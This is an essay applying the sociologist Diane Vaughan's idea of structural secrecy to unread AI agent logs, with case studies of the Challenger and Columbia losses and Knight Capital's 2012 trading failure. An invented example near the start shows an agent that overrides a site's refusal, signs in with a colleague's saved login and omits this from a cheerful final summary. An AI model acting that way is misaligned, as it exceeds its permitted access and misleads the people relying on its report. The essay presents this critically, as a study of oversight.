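# Structural secrecy and unread logs in operations run by AI agents

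## What structural secrecy means and what an AI agent's log contains

Structural secrecy is the way an organization's divisions, hierarchy, paperwork and relations with regulators undermine its ability to know and interpret danger, without anyone intending to conceal anything. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA had collected evidence of trouble in the shuttle's rocket boosters for years before the accident.

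A similar problem may now be arising in work that companies hand to AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can act through tools, for example to run commands, browse the web or edit files. A run is one agent's attempt at one task, from start to stop. The software around the agent usually stores a record of each run, called a log, transcript or trace. A company can therefore have a detailed written account of what its agents did that no employee has read. The cause might be structural secrecy, or something simpler, such as thrift or carelessness. Two NASA accidents, a trading firm's failure in 2012 and a series of agent incidents in 2026 can help tell these explanations apart.

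### Vaughan's term

Vaughan devotes chapter 7 of *The Challenger Launch Decision* (enlarged edition 2015, first published 1996) to structural secrecy. Her most compact definition is in a 1998 article, *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, where she wrote that the structure of organizations and of their relations with regulators "impedes knowledge and understanding of activities in the workplace".

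She traced the effect to features that all organizations share. As an organization grows, people in one part can no longer see what happens in the others. Division of labour, rank and geographic distance split up knowledge of tasks and goals, and outsiders understand little of a specialism's vocabulary. Rules meant to spread information can make the problem worse by generating paperwork that people don't read. An executive summary conveys the main points by leaving out other information.

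NASA guarded against this with Flight Readiness Review, a chain of meetings before each launch in which people from outside a work group challenged the group's risk assessment. Vaughan concluded that the reviewers still depended on the people under review. The shuttle had 60 million component parts, and there were more documents about them than anyone could absorb, so reviewers relied on oral briefings and could challenge only what the briefers presented.

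Structural secrecy is one of three parts of Vaughan's explanation of the normalization of deviance, and it makes little sense without the other two. Normalization of deviance is the process by which a work group comes to accept departures from what it expected because earlier departures did no harm. The first part of the explanation is what happened inside the group responsible for the boosters, whose engineers and managers analysed each new instance of damage, judged it tolerable, and measured the next instance against that judgement. The second is the culture of production, the inherited beliefs about what counts as proper work, which at NASA combined quantitative rigour, attention to cost and schedule, and obedience to procedure. This culture kept the group on its course, since its members could satisfy all of these demands and go on recommending launches. The third part, structural secrecy,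 explains why people outside the group, who might have noticed the trend and overturned the group's view of it, did not.

The word "secrecy" can wrongly suggest that someone hid information on purpose. Vaughan's 1998 article calls deliberate hiding "individual secrecy" and says that investigators wrongly accused NASA's managers of it. Vaughan herself began with a similar assumption. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), she recalled that she chose the Challenger launch as an example of organizational misconduct, relying on the official commission's finding that managers had broken rules. In the thirteenth month of the project, after picking the three most controversial violations for close study, she found that the managers had followed NASA's rules, and she dropped the misconduct hypothesis.

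Later summaries have again blurred the line between structural secrecy and deliberate secrecy. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a note on the book for readers interested in patient safety, describes knowledge scattered among silos and "a tendency toward secrecy within silos", which sounds like people keeping quiet. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) comes closer by defining the term as a lack of communication within NASA's layers of administration, but it omits that reviewers can understand less because they receive a great deal of communication. Secrecy in the everyday sense is studied separately, as in Costas and Grey's *Secrecy at Work*, which examines how people keep confidences and protect knowledge from competitors.

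Some critics doubt that structure and intent can be separated as neatly as Vaughan suggests. In *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, a hostile review of her book, Allinson (1998) quoted her statement in chapter 7 that "top NASA officials purposefully weakened the internal safety system". He argued that anything done on purpose cannot belong to the banal routine of organizational life, and he blamed the disaster on the lack of a "safety first" priority. This is a fair objection to calling the whole affair a mistake. It is a weaker objection to the concept of structural secrecy, since officials can deliberately cut a safety staff without meaning to hide a defect they may not know about. Similarly, a company can deliberately save money by not paying anyone to read its agents' logs without intending the ignorance that results.

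Structural secrecy also differs from a lack of data. If nobody measured something, reorganizing departments could not have brought the measurement to the people who needed it. NASA had the relevant booster data before the launch, though nobody had charted damage against temperature.

### One run and its log

An agent's log typically holds the instruction that started the run, the messages that followed, every tool call and its result, and often the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts or answers. The format varies. Daniel Vaughan (2026), a blogger on coding agents and not the sociologist, wrote that Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, keeps files that record each turn of a session, along with structured traces for analyzing performance and measuring how much text the model consumes.

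An invented example shows what such a record looks like. A kitchen equipment wholesaler uses an agent that an outside contractor set up, and a buyer on the purchasing team wants the week's prices for forty products.

| Step | What the log records | Who else may hold a trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The buyer's instruction: collect forty prices from suppliers' public web pages and put them in a spreadsheet | The purchasing team |
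| 2 | Reasoning: a plan to visit each supplier's page in turn | The model's developer |
| 3 | Tool calls: the agent opens the pages and copies 31 prices | The suppliers, in their web servers' records |
| 4 | An error: the last supplier's site refuses the agent and asks automated visitors to stay away | That supplier |
| 5 | Reasoning: nine prices are missing, so another source is needed | The model's developer |
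| 6 | Tool call: the agent searches the company's shared folders for the supplier's name | The platform team |
| 7 | Result: a file containing a colleague's saved login for the supplier's customer portal | The platform team |
| 8 | Reasoning: the portal probably shows the same prices | The model's developer |
| 9 | Tool calls: the agent signs in as the colleague and copies nine prices | The supplier and the security team |
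| 10 | Final summary: "Done! All 40 prices are in the sheet. Have a great week!" | The purchasing team |

Every statement of fact in the summary is true, but a buyer who reads it doesn't learn about the refusal, the search through shared folders or the borrowed login. The summary also omits that nine of the forty figures came from a customer portal, where the wholesaler may see negotiated prices that differ from the public ones. Some of the prices in the spreadsheet could therefore be wrong as well as improperly obtained. The log records all of this in order, and in this example it would take a minute to read. But real runs can go on for hundreds of steps, and a fleet may produce thousands of runs in a day.

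The buyer had asked for public pages, so the detour is a small case of misalignment, meaning model behaviour that departs from what its developers or users intended. A sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems, might have kept the agent out of the shared folders, but in this example the contractor had given it access to them.

The table also shows that many parties may each hold part of the record. The purchasing team runs the agent and sees the instruction and the summary. The platform team maintains the software the agent runs on and stores the full log, but has no particular reason to know that the buyer wanted public prices only. In the security team's records, the agent's visit to the portal looks like an ordinary sign-in by the colleague. The contractor has the settings that determined what the agent could open. The model's developer may keep the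 text that passed through its servers, depending on the contract. The supplier, whose site the agent entered against the supplier's stated wishes, has the strongest interest in what happened but no access to the agent's reasoning. It would see a refusal and then a valid login, and might never connect them.

The division can also exist within a single file. Daniel Vaughan reported in July 2026 that when one Codex agent delegates work to another, the log kept by the user's organization contains the delegated instructions only in encrypted form, which only OpenAI can decrypt. The organization therefore has a record of the instructions but cannot read it, and has to ask OpenAI if it wants to know why the second agent did something. This is one blogger's account of one product at one moment, and the design may change.

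Even a complete log is limited as evidence. The commands and results show what happened on the systems the agent touched, but the chain of thought is text the model produced and may not accurately describe what led to the action.

### Four questions to put to each case

Four questions help to locate a failure: did any log record the event, did anyone read the record, did the reader see a warning in it, and did the warning reach someone who could stop the work? A "no" to each question indicates a different kind of failure, and only some of these are structural secrecy.

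If no log recorded an event, the problem is usually just a lack of data, perhaps because nobody had switched on logging for that tool. The secrecy is structural when another organization has a record and the ordinary boundary between organizations keeps it there. For example, the wholesaler might store no record of sign-ins to outside websites while the supplier stores all of them.

Whether an unread log is a case of structural secrecy depends on why nobody read it. The first reader may be a monitor, software that reads logs and flags runs that look dangerous or out of bounds. The monitor is often another AI model, and it may send an alert asking a person to look. GovAI's *Visibility into AI Agents* recommends real-time monitoring to deployers, the companies that run agents for users, partly because it can pick up misbehaviour that a user has missed. If nobody opens the alert, no one responsible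 has read the log. This is structural secrecy if a team whose job is storage holds the log, or if there is more to read than the available people could get through. It is ordinary negligence if one person had the duty, time and access to read it and didn't.

A reader may also look at the right lines and see nothing wrong. Suppose someone on the security team notices the portal sign-in and takes it for routine. If the purchasing team knew that the task covered only public pages and the security team did not, the division of labour hid the entry's meaning. If the reader knew about the restriction but had watched dozens of similar sign-ins pass without harm, the mistake is an example of the normalization of deviance, and more communication between departments would not have prevented it.

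The last question is whether a warning was escalated, meaning passed to someone with authority to stop the work. Secrecy is structural when a warning gets no further than the contractor or its client because neither contract assigns responsibility for it. A supervisor who withholds the warning to protect a deadline is concealing it. If someone with authority receives a clear warning and lets the work continue, the warning was escalated and the failure was one of judgement.

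*Organizational Disasters* (Choo, 2008) draws comparable distinctions for disasters in other fields. It reviews cases including the collapse of Barings Bank and the Enron scandal, and sorts the information failures behind such events into epistemic blind spots, risk denial and structural impediment. Only the last label refers to how an organization is structured.

Investigators mostly answer the four questions through retrospective review, which means reading stored logs after an event to find what people missed. Hindsight distorts their judgment of whether a reader saw a warning. Vaughan found that signals of danger that seemed clear to the public after the accident had seemed weak, mixed or routine to the engineers when they received them. A log entry that looks damning once the consequences are known may have been one of ten thousand similar lines that day.

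### A hypothesis about agent logs

Vaughan developed the term from the study of human organizations. Applying it to the logs of AI agents is a hypothesis, and no scholar appears to have done so as of October 2026. The closest discussion is the entry *Structural Secrecy* in Orange Pill Wiki, an online reference of uncertain authorship, which connects the idea to the opacity of language models and to hurried review of the code they write. The entry concerns what people cannot see inside a model, not logs that they could read but may leave unread.

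Related work takes other approaches to the problem. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that putting a human in the loop is not enough to oversee agents, and examine auditing after the fact, monitoring in real time, and steering. Researchers at Oxford and SaferAI applied safety methods from aviation, nuclear power and chemical plants to the coding agents inside AI laboratories, as reported in Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*.

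The term may not carry over to AI agents, for two reasons. NASA's reviewers received an account of risk prepared by engineers who knew the hardware. With an agent there may be no such group, and it may be that nobody inside or outside understands what happened. Agents also leave better records than people do. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) observes that developers can design agents to record their activities automatically in detail, and that agents' actions are arguably more legible than those of humans. If a complete log is easy to search, a case may need no explanation beyond the fact that nobody looked. However, Vaughan observed that more information can leave an organization knowing less, and the summary at the end of a run resembles the briefings on which NASA's reviewers relied.

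The concept's breadth is also a problem. If its causes are present in every organization, they cannot by themselves explain why one organization failed. Vaughan (2024), in *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, compared NASA with US air traffic control, which was also chronically underfunded but largely kept its operations safe. A finding of structural secrecy in an agent incident must therefore identify the specific record, who held it, who could have acted on it, and the division, rule or volume of paper that kept it from them. If one person read the warning and ignored or hid it, or if no record existed, structural secrecy does not explain the incident.

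## NASA's Challenger and Columbia losses

The loss of the Challenger is unusually well documented. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, often called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers, published its report in June 1986 and traced the failed booster joint back to a pressure test nine years earlier. We can therefore tell who had each warning, who lacked it, and often what kept the warning from reaching them. The loss of the Columbia in 2003 provides a second test of Vaughan's explanation, though not an independent one, because she worked for the investigators.

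### The joint and its reviewers

Each of the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters was a stack of steel segments that crews joined at the launch site. Two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, sealed each of these "field joints," and putty in front of them was meant to keep hot gas away. Another pair of rings sealed the joint at the nozzle. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built the rocket motors, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the contract. Neither organization expected hot gas to touch the rings.

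Before each launch the hardware went through Flight Readiness Review in four steps. The contractor certified its work in writing (Level IV), and project managers at Marshall examined the certification (Level III). The shuttle program manager at Johnson Space Center in Houston reviewed it next (Level II). About two weeks before launch, NASA's associate administrator for space flight chaired the last review (Level I). In January 1986 Lawrence Mulloy ran the booster project at Marshall, Arnold Aldrich was the shuttle program manager, and Jesse Moore was the associate administrator.

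In the 1977 test, engineers filled a motor case with pressurized water and found that the joint opened slightly under load, although Thiokol had calculated that it would close. This opening reduces the metal's squeeze on the rings just as the motor ignites. Thiokol's engineers did not think this would cause significant problems, but engineers at Marshall did. One of them, Leon Ray, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. In January 1978 and January 1979, his branch chief signed memos drafted by Ray that objected to the design. The first warned of hot gas leaks and catastrophic failure. The Commission found no reply to either memo, and Thiokol apparently never received copies. In this early dispute, NASA's engineers objected to the joint and the contractor defended it, the reverse of the 1986 dispute.

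Gas first damaged a primary O-ring in flight on the shuttle's second mission, in November 1981, eroding it by 0.053 inches. Nobody reported the damage at the Level I review for the next flight or gave it a number in Marshall's problem tracking system. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the second ring might not seal once the joint had opened, and reclassified the joint as Criticality 1, the category for a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. Several documents at Marshall and Thiokol kept the old classification long afterwards. Mulloy and other managers still believed that the second ring would work unless the dimensions of the parts combined in the worst possible way.

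### What each level passed on

After a flight in February 1984 returned with more O-ring erosion, Thiokol calculated that gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of a ring. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still held pressure. Based on that margin of about five percent, Level I agreed to fly, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion". NASA's deputy administrator then ordered a formal review of the sealing procedures, which was completed in August 1985.

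In January 1985 a mission launched with its joints at 53°F (12°C), the coldest so far. Gas got past the primary ring in two field joints, and for the first time a secondary ring showed the effect of heat. Mulloy asked Thiokol for a full history of the erosion. Thiokol's analysis named cold as a factor for the first time, and Mulloy took an 18-page briefing to the review at Marshall. By the Level I review on 21 February, according to the Commission, the briefing had been reduced to a one-page chart. The chart classed the risk as acceptable because of limited exposure and redundancy, although NASA had officially stopped counting on redundancy two years earlier. It omitted temperature, the observation most likely to cast doubt on that verdict.

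That June, Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight and found that the primary ring had never sealed. Gas had eroded it by 0.171 inches, against a predicted maximum of 0.070, and had begun to erode the secondary ring. Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, which under Marshall's rules barred every later launch until engineers had fixed the problem or could show that it would not recur. He then waived the constraint for six flights in a row.

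A waiver sounded to Rogers like setting a safety rule aside. Mulloy explained that the constraint meant he had to bring the latest damage to each Flight Readiness Review and show that it was within previous experience. NASA required launch constraints to be reported to Level II, but neither Aldrich nor Moore knew of this one, and the Commission found no mention of it or its waivers in any Flight Readiness Review briefing.

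The constraint then dropped out of the tracking system too. In December 1985 Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems open for six months or more. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, wrote the memo requesting closure. When Rogers asked why he would close a problem that his colleagues were still trying to fix, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's staff recorded the contractor's closure on 18 December and marked the problem closed on 23 January 1986, five days before the launch. Mulloy testified that he had rejected the request, so these entries were mistakes, and that because of them nobody raised the constraint at Challenger's readiness review. The dates only partly support him, because the Level I review took place on 15 January, after the first entry but before the second.

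The most alarming warnings stayed inside Thiokol. On 31 July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who worked on the seals, warned his vice president, Robert Lund, that the same failure in a field joint would be catastrophic and cost lives. Robert Ebeling, another engineer, began an October report with "HELP!" and by December was telling colleagues that Thiokol should stop shipping motors. When asked whether he had voiced this concern, he replied, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

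Headquarters did receive the full history once. On 19 August 1985 managers from Thiokol and Marshall presented every known case of erosion there and described the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint as "most critical". They also advised that it was safe to keep flying if crews leak-tested the joints at high pressure. The Commission held that this history was detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight. The briefing is hard to reconcile with any explanation based on secrecy, structural or otherwise, because the information reached the top. But it came with that safety advice from the people who knew the joint best, and it bypassed Aldrich's office. Five months later the readiness papers for the Challenger's flight, a pile several inches thick, did not mention the O-rings.

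### The night before the launch

The forecast for the early morning of 28 January was 22°F (−6°C). Ebeling gathered Thiokol's engineers, and at 5:45 p.m. Eastern time the company told Marshall by telephone that the launch should wait. Judson Lovingood, deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle office, recommended alerting Aldrich. Stanley Reinartz, the office's manager, did not alert him and confirmed to the Commission that this was his decision.

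A second call began at 8:45 p.m. and linked 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida. Thiokol's engineers reviewed the earlier damage and the effect of cold on rubber, and Lund recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F. Mulloy disputed the reasoning. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. In Utah, Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued until they saw that they were not persuading the managers. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision, and Thiokol came back on the line to recommend launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

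People at the other two sites took the silence for agreement. Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, an essay that drew lessons from Challenger for wildfire crews, added that the engineers in Utah did not know they had support at those sites. While Thiokol's managers conferred, people in Alabama and Florida expected a cancellation, and Marshall's top decision maker was listing whom to call to stop the launch.

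At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich and told him that rough seas were driving back the ships that would recover the spent boosters. They did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy explained that he had to report the weather because it was outside NASA's launch criterion for the recovery area. NASA had no criterion for the temperature of a joint, so he regarded Thiokol's objection as a Level III matter that Level III had resolved. Aldrich, Moore, launch director Gene Thomas and the director of Kennedy Space Center testified that they had not known of the objection. Thomas said he would not have launched had he known.

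Structure explains only part of this last failure. Mulloy and Reinartz had heard the warning, and Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, had kept arguing with them in person for a delay after the conference. A rule gave them a reason not to report the dispute, but no rule prevented them from mentioning it in a call they were making anyway.

### The temperatures nobody put together

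The night before Challenger's launch, engineers and managers argued about whether cold affected the O-rings. Thiokol's engineers pointed to the damage on a flight launched at 53°F. Someone on the call answered that gas had also leaked past an O-ring on a flight launched at 75°F. The managers were comparing only flights that had suffered damage, and for the field joints those had launched at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. Since these flights had launched in both cold and warm weather, one could reasonably conclude from them that temperature made little difference.

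The list leaves out the flights that had no damage. Across all flights, the Commission counted damage on three of the 20 with joints at 66°F or above, and on all four with joints at 63°F or below. No shuttle had flown with joints between those temperatures. The joint on the Challenger was at 31°F.

A recount from the Commission's table of flights confirms the figures, but they cover only field joints, and the 20 warm flights include one whose rings nobody could inspect because its boosters sank. A rival explanation is the leak test on the field joints. NASA raised the pressure of this test in February 1984, which blew holes in the putty and let jets of gas reach the rings. All four cold flights came after that change.

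| Flights counted | Damage at 63°F or below | Damage at 66°F or above |
|---|---|---|
| As the Commission counted them | 4 of 4 | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Leaving out the flight whose boosters sank | 4 of 4 | 3 of 19 (16%) |
| Only flights after the leak-test change | 4 of 4 | 2 of 11 (18%) |
| Nozzle joints included, sunken boosters left out | 4 of 4 | 10 of 19 (53%) |

The contrast between cold and warm flights holds after accounting for the change in the leak test, but it is much weaker if damage to nozzle joints is also counted. If temperature had no effect and the seven flights with field-joint damage fell at random among the 23 with recovered boosters, the chance that the four coldest would all be among the seven is about 0.4 percent. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the Commission chose its 65°F cutoff after seeing the results. Still, a chart of all the flights would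 have made it hard to claim that temperature was irrelevant.

Nobody had charted O-ring damage against temperature for all the earlier flights. The Commission compiled its table from Thiokol's reports and flight data, and it found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had done such an analysis. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, an article by an aviation safety consultancy, repeats the statistician Edward Tufte's argument that a complete display would probably have changed the decision, but cautions that it is unclear how much of the data anyone had gathered in one place. Some of the data had to be calculated, because a ring's temperature differs from that of the air. Mulloy testified that the 53°F figure for one earlier launch came from a calculation specific to that launch. According to Vaughan, the engineers also had to meet an evening deadline, so they split up the charts, and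 some wrote the recommendation without having seen the data charts.

Anyone who studies only the agent logs that a monitor has flagged risks the same mistake. They cannot judge whether a condition makes trouble more likely without also studying the uneventful runs.

### How structure kept outsiders from knowing

Vaughan had the idea of structural secrecy before the Challenger accident, though she was certainly looking for an example. *Risk in the rules* (Davies, 1996), an interview with her, reports that she agreed in December 1985 to write a paper about secrecy in organizations and was still thinking about it when the Challenger broke apart a month later.

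Specialization is the easiest mechanism to overlook, because the information can be in plain view. John Young, the chief astronaut, called the joint "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about", though it had been on NASA's list of critical items since 1980 and officials at Levels I and II had approved a waiver for it in 1983. To see what the entry implied, a reader had to understand how the joint bent and how fast cold rubber springs back. Different groups also used words differently. Aldrich found after the accident that the booster project had not classed erosion as an anomaly, so it had never sent his office the reports that anomalies required. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan said that the Commission, too, had not understood the language of a NASA manager it was questioning.

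Summarizing information for higher levels of NASA caused harm even when the summary stated the conclusion accurately. According to Vaughan (2006), in *Changing NASA*, the engineers and managers working on the joint sent their diagnosis up the hierarchy, and Flight Readiness Review ratified it. NASA made this worse by tracking only what fell outside previous experience. Once the project accepted an instance of damage, it became part of that experience, so later damage of the same size was no longer tracked.

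The papers for the Challenger's flight contained no warning about the O-rings, but paperwork still obscured the problem with the joint. In Vaughan's account, managers and engineers were working evenings and weekends to process the forms for each launch, and they came to feel that once they had followed every procedure they had done all they could for safety. Ebeling complained in October 1985 that the team working on the seals was producing more instructional paper than engineering data. In the Commission's view, the list of critical items was also so long that each entry seemed less serious.

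NASA also had safety staff who were supposed to question the engineers but depended on them. The agency had cut its safety staff and handed more of the work to contractors. Its internal safety offices relied on NASA for money and authority and could not run their own tests. An outside panel was independent but inspected only occasionally. Safety staff did not hear of a problem unless a project defined it as serious. The Commission found that no one had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference on 27 January. There was also none on the team that managed the countdown.

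### Misconduct or mistake

The Commission had much of the same evidence but put more weight on individuals. It found that Marshall's managers tended to keep serious problems in-house instead of passing them on, and that Thiokol's managers had overruled their engineers to accommodate a major customer. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of Marshall, summarizes the charge as being that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous and failed to tell senior officials. The press turned this into a story about engineers who saw the danger and managers who launched anyway to keep to the schedule.

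Vaughan found that the Thiokol engineers who objected on 27 January 1986 to launching Challenger had analysed the O-ring damage after earlier flights and recommended each time that NASA accept the risk and fly. Boisjoly, one of those engineers, testified that tests of the rings in the first 170 milliseconds after ignition had been his "comfort basis" for flying in normal conditions. When clean flights followed a damaged one, the problem seemed solved. The damage of January 1985 looked like the result of freak weather, and when erosion began to appear on every flight, it seemed to confirm that the engineers understood the joint. In this normalization of deviance, the people closest to the joint saw the warnings and accepted them, and organizational structure kept others from questioning their judgment.

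She also disputed parts of the story of that night. If managers had believed the morning launch was unsafe, they could have used the afternoon window, when forecasters expected 40 to 50°F. She wrote that some engineers favoured launching, but only opponents testified. Boisjoly told the Commission that nobody in the room in Utah spoke in favour of launching. Both accounts could be right if the engineers who agreed with the managers kept quiet or were elsewhere.

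Vaughan's claim that managers obeyed every launch decision rule is hard to accept in full. The Commission cited a written requirement to report launch constraints to Level II, and Aldrich testified that critical problems should have come to him.

In the afterword to the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow objected more broadly that Vaughan had used culture to explain what she should have explained by power. The teleconference gives his criticism some support. The engineers in Utah understood the danger well enough, but they lost the argument because four managers had the authority to end it and everyone on the line could tell that the customer was displeased. Calling this a shared culture spreads responsibility to people who had no vote.

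Vaughan's writings contain a reply to Perrow, though she did not address it to him. In her 1997 essay, she wrote that hierarchical power had a devastating effect on the discussion because rank determined who felt free to speak. She also placed much of the power higher up, with Congress, the White House and NASA's leaders, who had promised more flights than the budget could support. The Commission focused on middle managers and gave those decisions less attention. Her reply works well for 1981 to 1985, when the engineers themselves recommended flight and nobody had to overrule them, but less well for the half-hour caucus, when managers did overrule them. Power and structural secrecy operated together there, because the engineers' silence after the caucus hid their dissent from the other two sites.

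### Columbia

The two explanations imply different remedies. If particular managers and loose rules had caused the accident, new managers and tighter rules should have prevented another. After 1986, NASA opened every level of Flight Readiness Review to engineers, set up a system to track anomalies over time, brought astronauts into management and created a safety office at headquarters.

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. Foam had been hitting the shuttle since its first flight in 1981. NASA had expected to replace damaged heat tiles between missions, so it treated the strikes as a maintenance matter. Engineers had written anxious memos about the O-rings for years, but Vaughan found no comparable paper trail about foam.

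This time people throughout the agency saw the evidence, a video of the foam strike, and there were 16 days before the shuttle would re-enter the atmosphere. Engineers wanted satellite images of the wing, but managers blocked their attempts to get them because the engineers had not gone through the proper channels. Taking the images would also have meant turning the orbiter, which would have prolonged the mission and probably disrupted the schedule for an important later launch. The head of the Mission Management Team, who was responsible for both schedule and safety, repeated the established view that foam was not a danger. According to Vaughan, managers based that view on one influential person's opinion but asked the engineers for hard data, in effect requiring them to prove that the shuttle was unsafe. The engineers eventually stopped pushing. Safety staff attended the team's meeting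 and did not object. On 1 February the damaged wing failed during re-entry, and the seven astronauts died.

Applying the term "structural secrecy" to both losses makes them seem more alike than they were. In 1986 NASA had information that it failed to bring together. The most important record in the 2003 Columbia loss, a picture of the wing, never existed because managers turned down the people who asked for it. To cover Columbia, the concept has to include structures that stop an organization from finding something out, as well as those that stop it from sharing what it has. The refusal also looks like a plain use of authority, which is closer to Perrow's reading than to the account of reviewers who could not have known better.

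The Columbia Accident Investigation Board nonetheless found the same organizational causes. Chapter 8 of its report, "History as Cause", compares the two accidents and argues that decisions by politicians, managers and engineers combined to cause both. Vaughan wrote most of that chapter, so its agreement with her theory is weaker evidence than an independent author's would be. Other chapters contain a finding that does not depend on her interpretation. The Commission had told NASA in 1986 to set up an independent safety office with direct authority over all the others. Seventeen years later the headquarters office still lacked that authority, and the safety offices at NASA's centres were still funded by the activities they were supposed to check.

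## Knight Capital's unread warning emails, 2012

At Knight Capital, a stockbroking firm in New Jersey, software wrote the warnings and sent them straight to staff, whereas at NASA people decided which warnings to write down and pass on. On the morning of 1 August 2012, a group of Knight employees received 97 automated emails naming a fault in the firm's trading system, and nobody acted on them. When the stock market opened, the fault made the system buy and sell huge numbers of shares that no customer had asked for. This trading lasted about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million.

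The main public account is the 2013 *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*, in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, fined Knight $12 million for inadequate risk controls. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC wrote the order to establish that the firm had broken a rule, so it covers Knight's controls in detail but contains almost nothing about what its employees were thinking.

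### The eighth server

Knight accounted for about ten percent of trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, a router called SMARS, took in customers' "parent" orders and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges and other trading venues. If a customer wants 1,000 shares, for example, a router might send child orders for 100 at a time. It needs a running count of the shares bought so that it stops at 1,000.

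SMARS, Knight's order router, still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. Power Peg had originally relied on a count of executed shares to stop when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. The function could still run, but it would no longer stop once an order was filled.

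In 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors, due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused a yes-or-no setting, called a flag, that had once switched Power Peg on. Reusing the flag was safe only if every server had the new code.

Knight began installing the code on 27 July, a few of SMARS's eight servers at a time, but a technician missed one. No second technician checked the work, no written procedure required it, and nobody noticed that the eighth server still held Power Peg. On 1 August seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS.

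While processing 212 small customer orders, the router made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The SEC (2013) gave 4 million as the number of orders sent in its press release, but its formal order used that figure for completed trades and said only that the router sent "millions" of orders. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and owing about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, which it had sold without owning them. Its trading also moved market prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than ten percent while Knight accounted for over half the volume.

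The jrvarma.in blog post *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure* ranks the untested change of 2005 as the biggest failure and the lack of a second check in 2012 as perhaps the least serious. That seems right, since the missed server would probably have done far less damage if Power Peg had still been able to stop. It also means the worst mistake was seven years old, and the technician who copied the files may well have known nothing about it.

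### A message without an owner

Some customer orders that morning, separate from the 212, were for trading before the market opened, and they ran into the same fault. At about 8:01 a.m. an internal system began sending emails that referred to SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them when they arrived. The SEC concluded that the emails had given Knight a chance to find and fix the fault before the opening, and that nobody used them to diagnose the problem afterwards.

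A distinction between three kinds of monitoring output helps to explain this. It comes from *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Google's book on running large computer systems, written by the founder of the company's reliability team. An alert means that a person must act immediately, and a ticket means that a person must act within days. A log is kept for later diagnosis, and nobody is expected to read it unless something else prompts them. The founder considers a system fundamentally flawed if it needs a person to read an email and decide whether to act.

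Knight's emails reached people's inboxes as alerts would, but the firm treated them as a log. To make them alerts, Knight would have had to send fewer of them and assign them to a particular person on duty who was obliged to respond and knew whom to call. Google aims for no more than two events per on-call shift of 8 to 12 hours, so that an engineer has time to investigate each one thoroughly. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a later chapter, describes a team that received so many email alerts that it could not diagnose them and switched them off. A single message to one responsible engineer might have been enough at Knight, but marking all 97 emails as urgent would not have been.

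In a 2013 post on his blog Kitchen Soap, *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident*, the engineer John Allspaw warned against reading too much into the emails. He argued that the SEC had listed what Knight failed to do without explaining why its staff acted as they did. The SEC's order does not say who received the emails, whether they had received such messages before, or whether they trusted them. Allspaw also asked whether the order's paragraph on the emails would read differently if there had been one email, or 10,000. These are good objections. If similar messages had arrived on many uneventful mornings, ignoring them was a reasonable habit, and we can't tell whether they had from the messages of 1 August alone.

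The wording may also have misled anyone who did glance at an email. Knight had not used Power Peg for nine years, so "Power Peg disabled" could seem to describe the normal state. The message would have alarmed only someone who knew that the new code should by then have replaced Power Peg on every server.

### After the market opened

Knight's senior staff did see a second warning. At the market opening, they noticed large positions in the 33 Account on PMON, the firm's main risk-monitoring tool. This internal account temporarily held trades that the firm's systems could not match to a customer's order, and the unwanted trades were accumulating there. Because the account mixed trades from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the unwanted ones had come from. PMON raised no automatic alerts, did not display each account's limits, and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight therefore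 relied on someone watching a screen for problems, an arrangement that Google's teams avoid.

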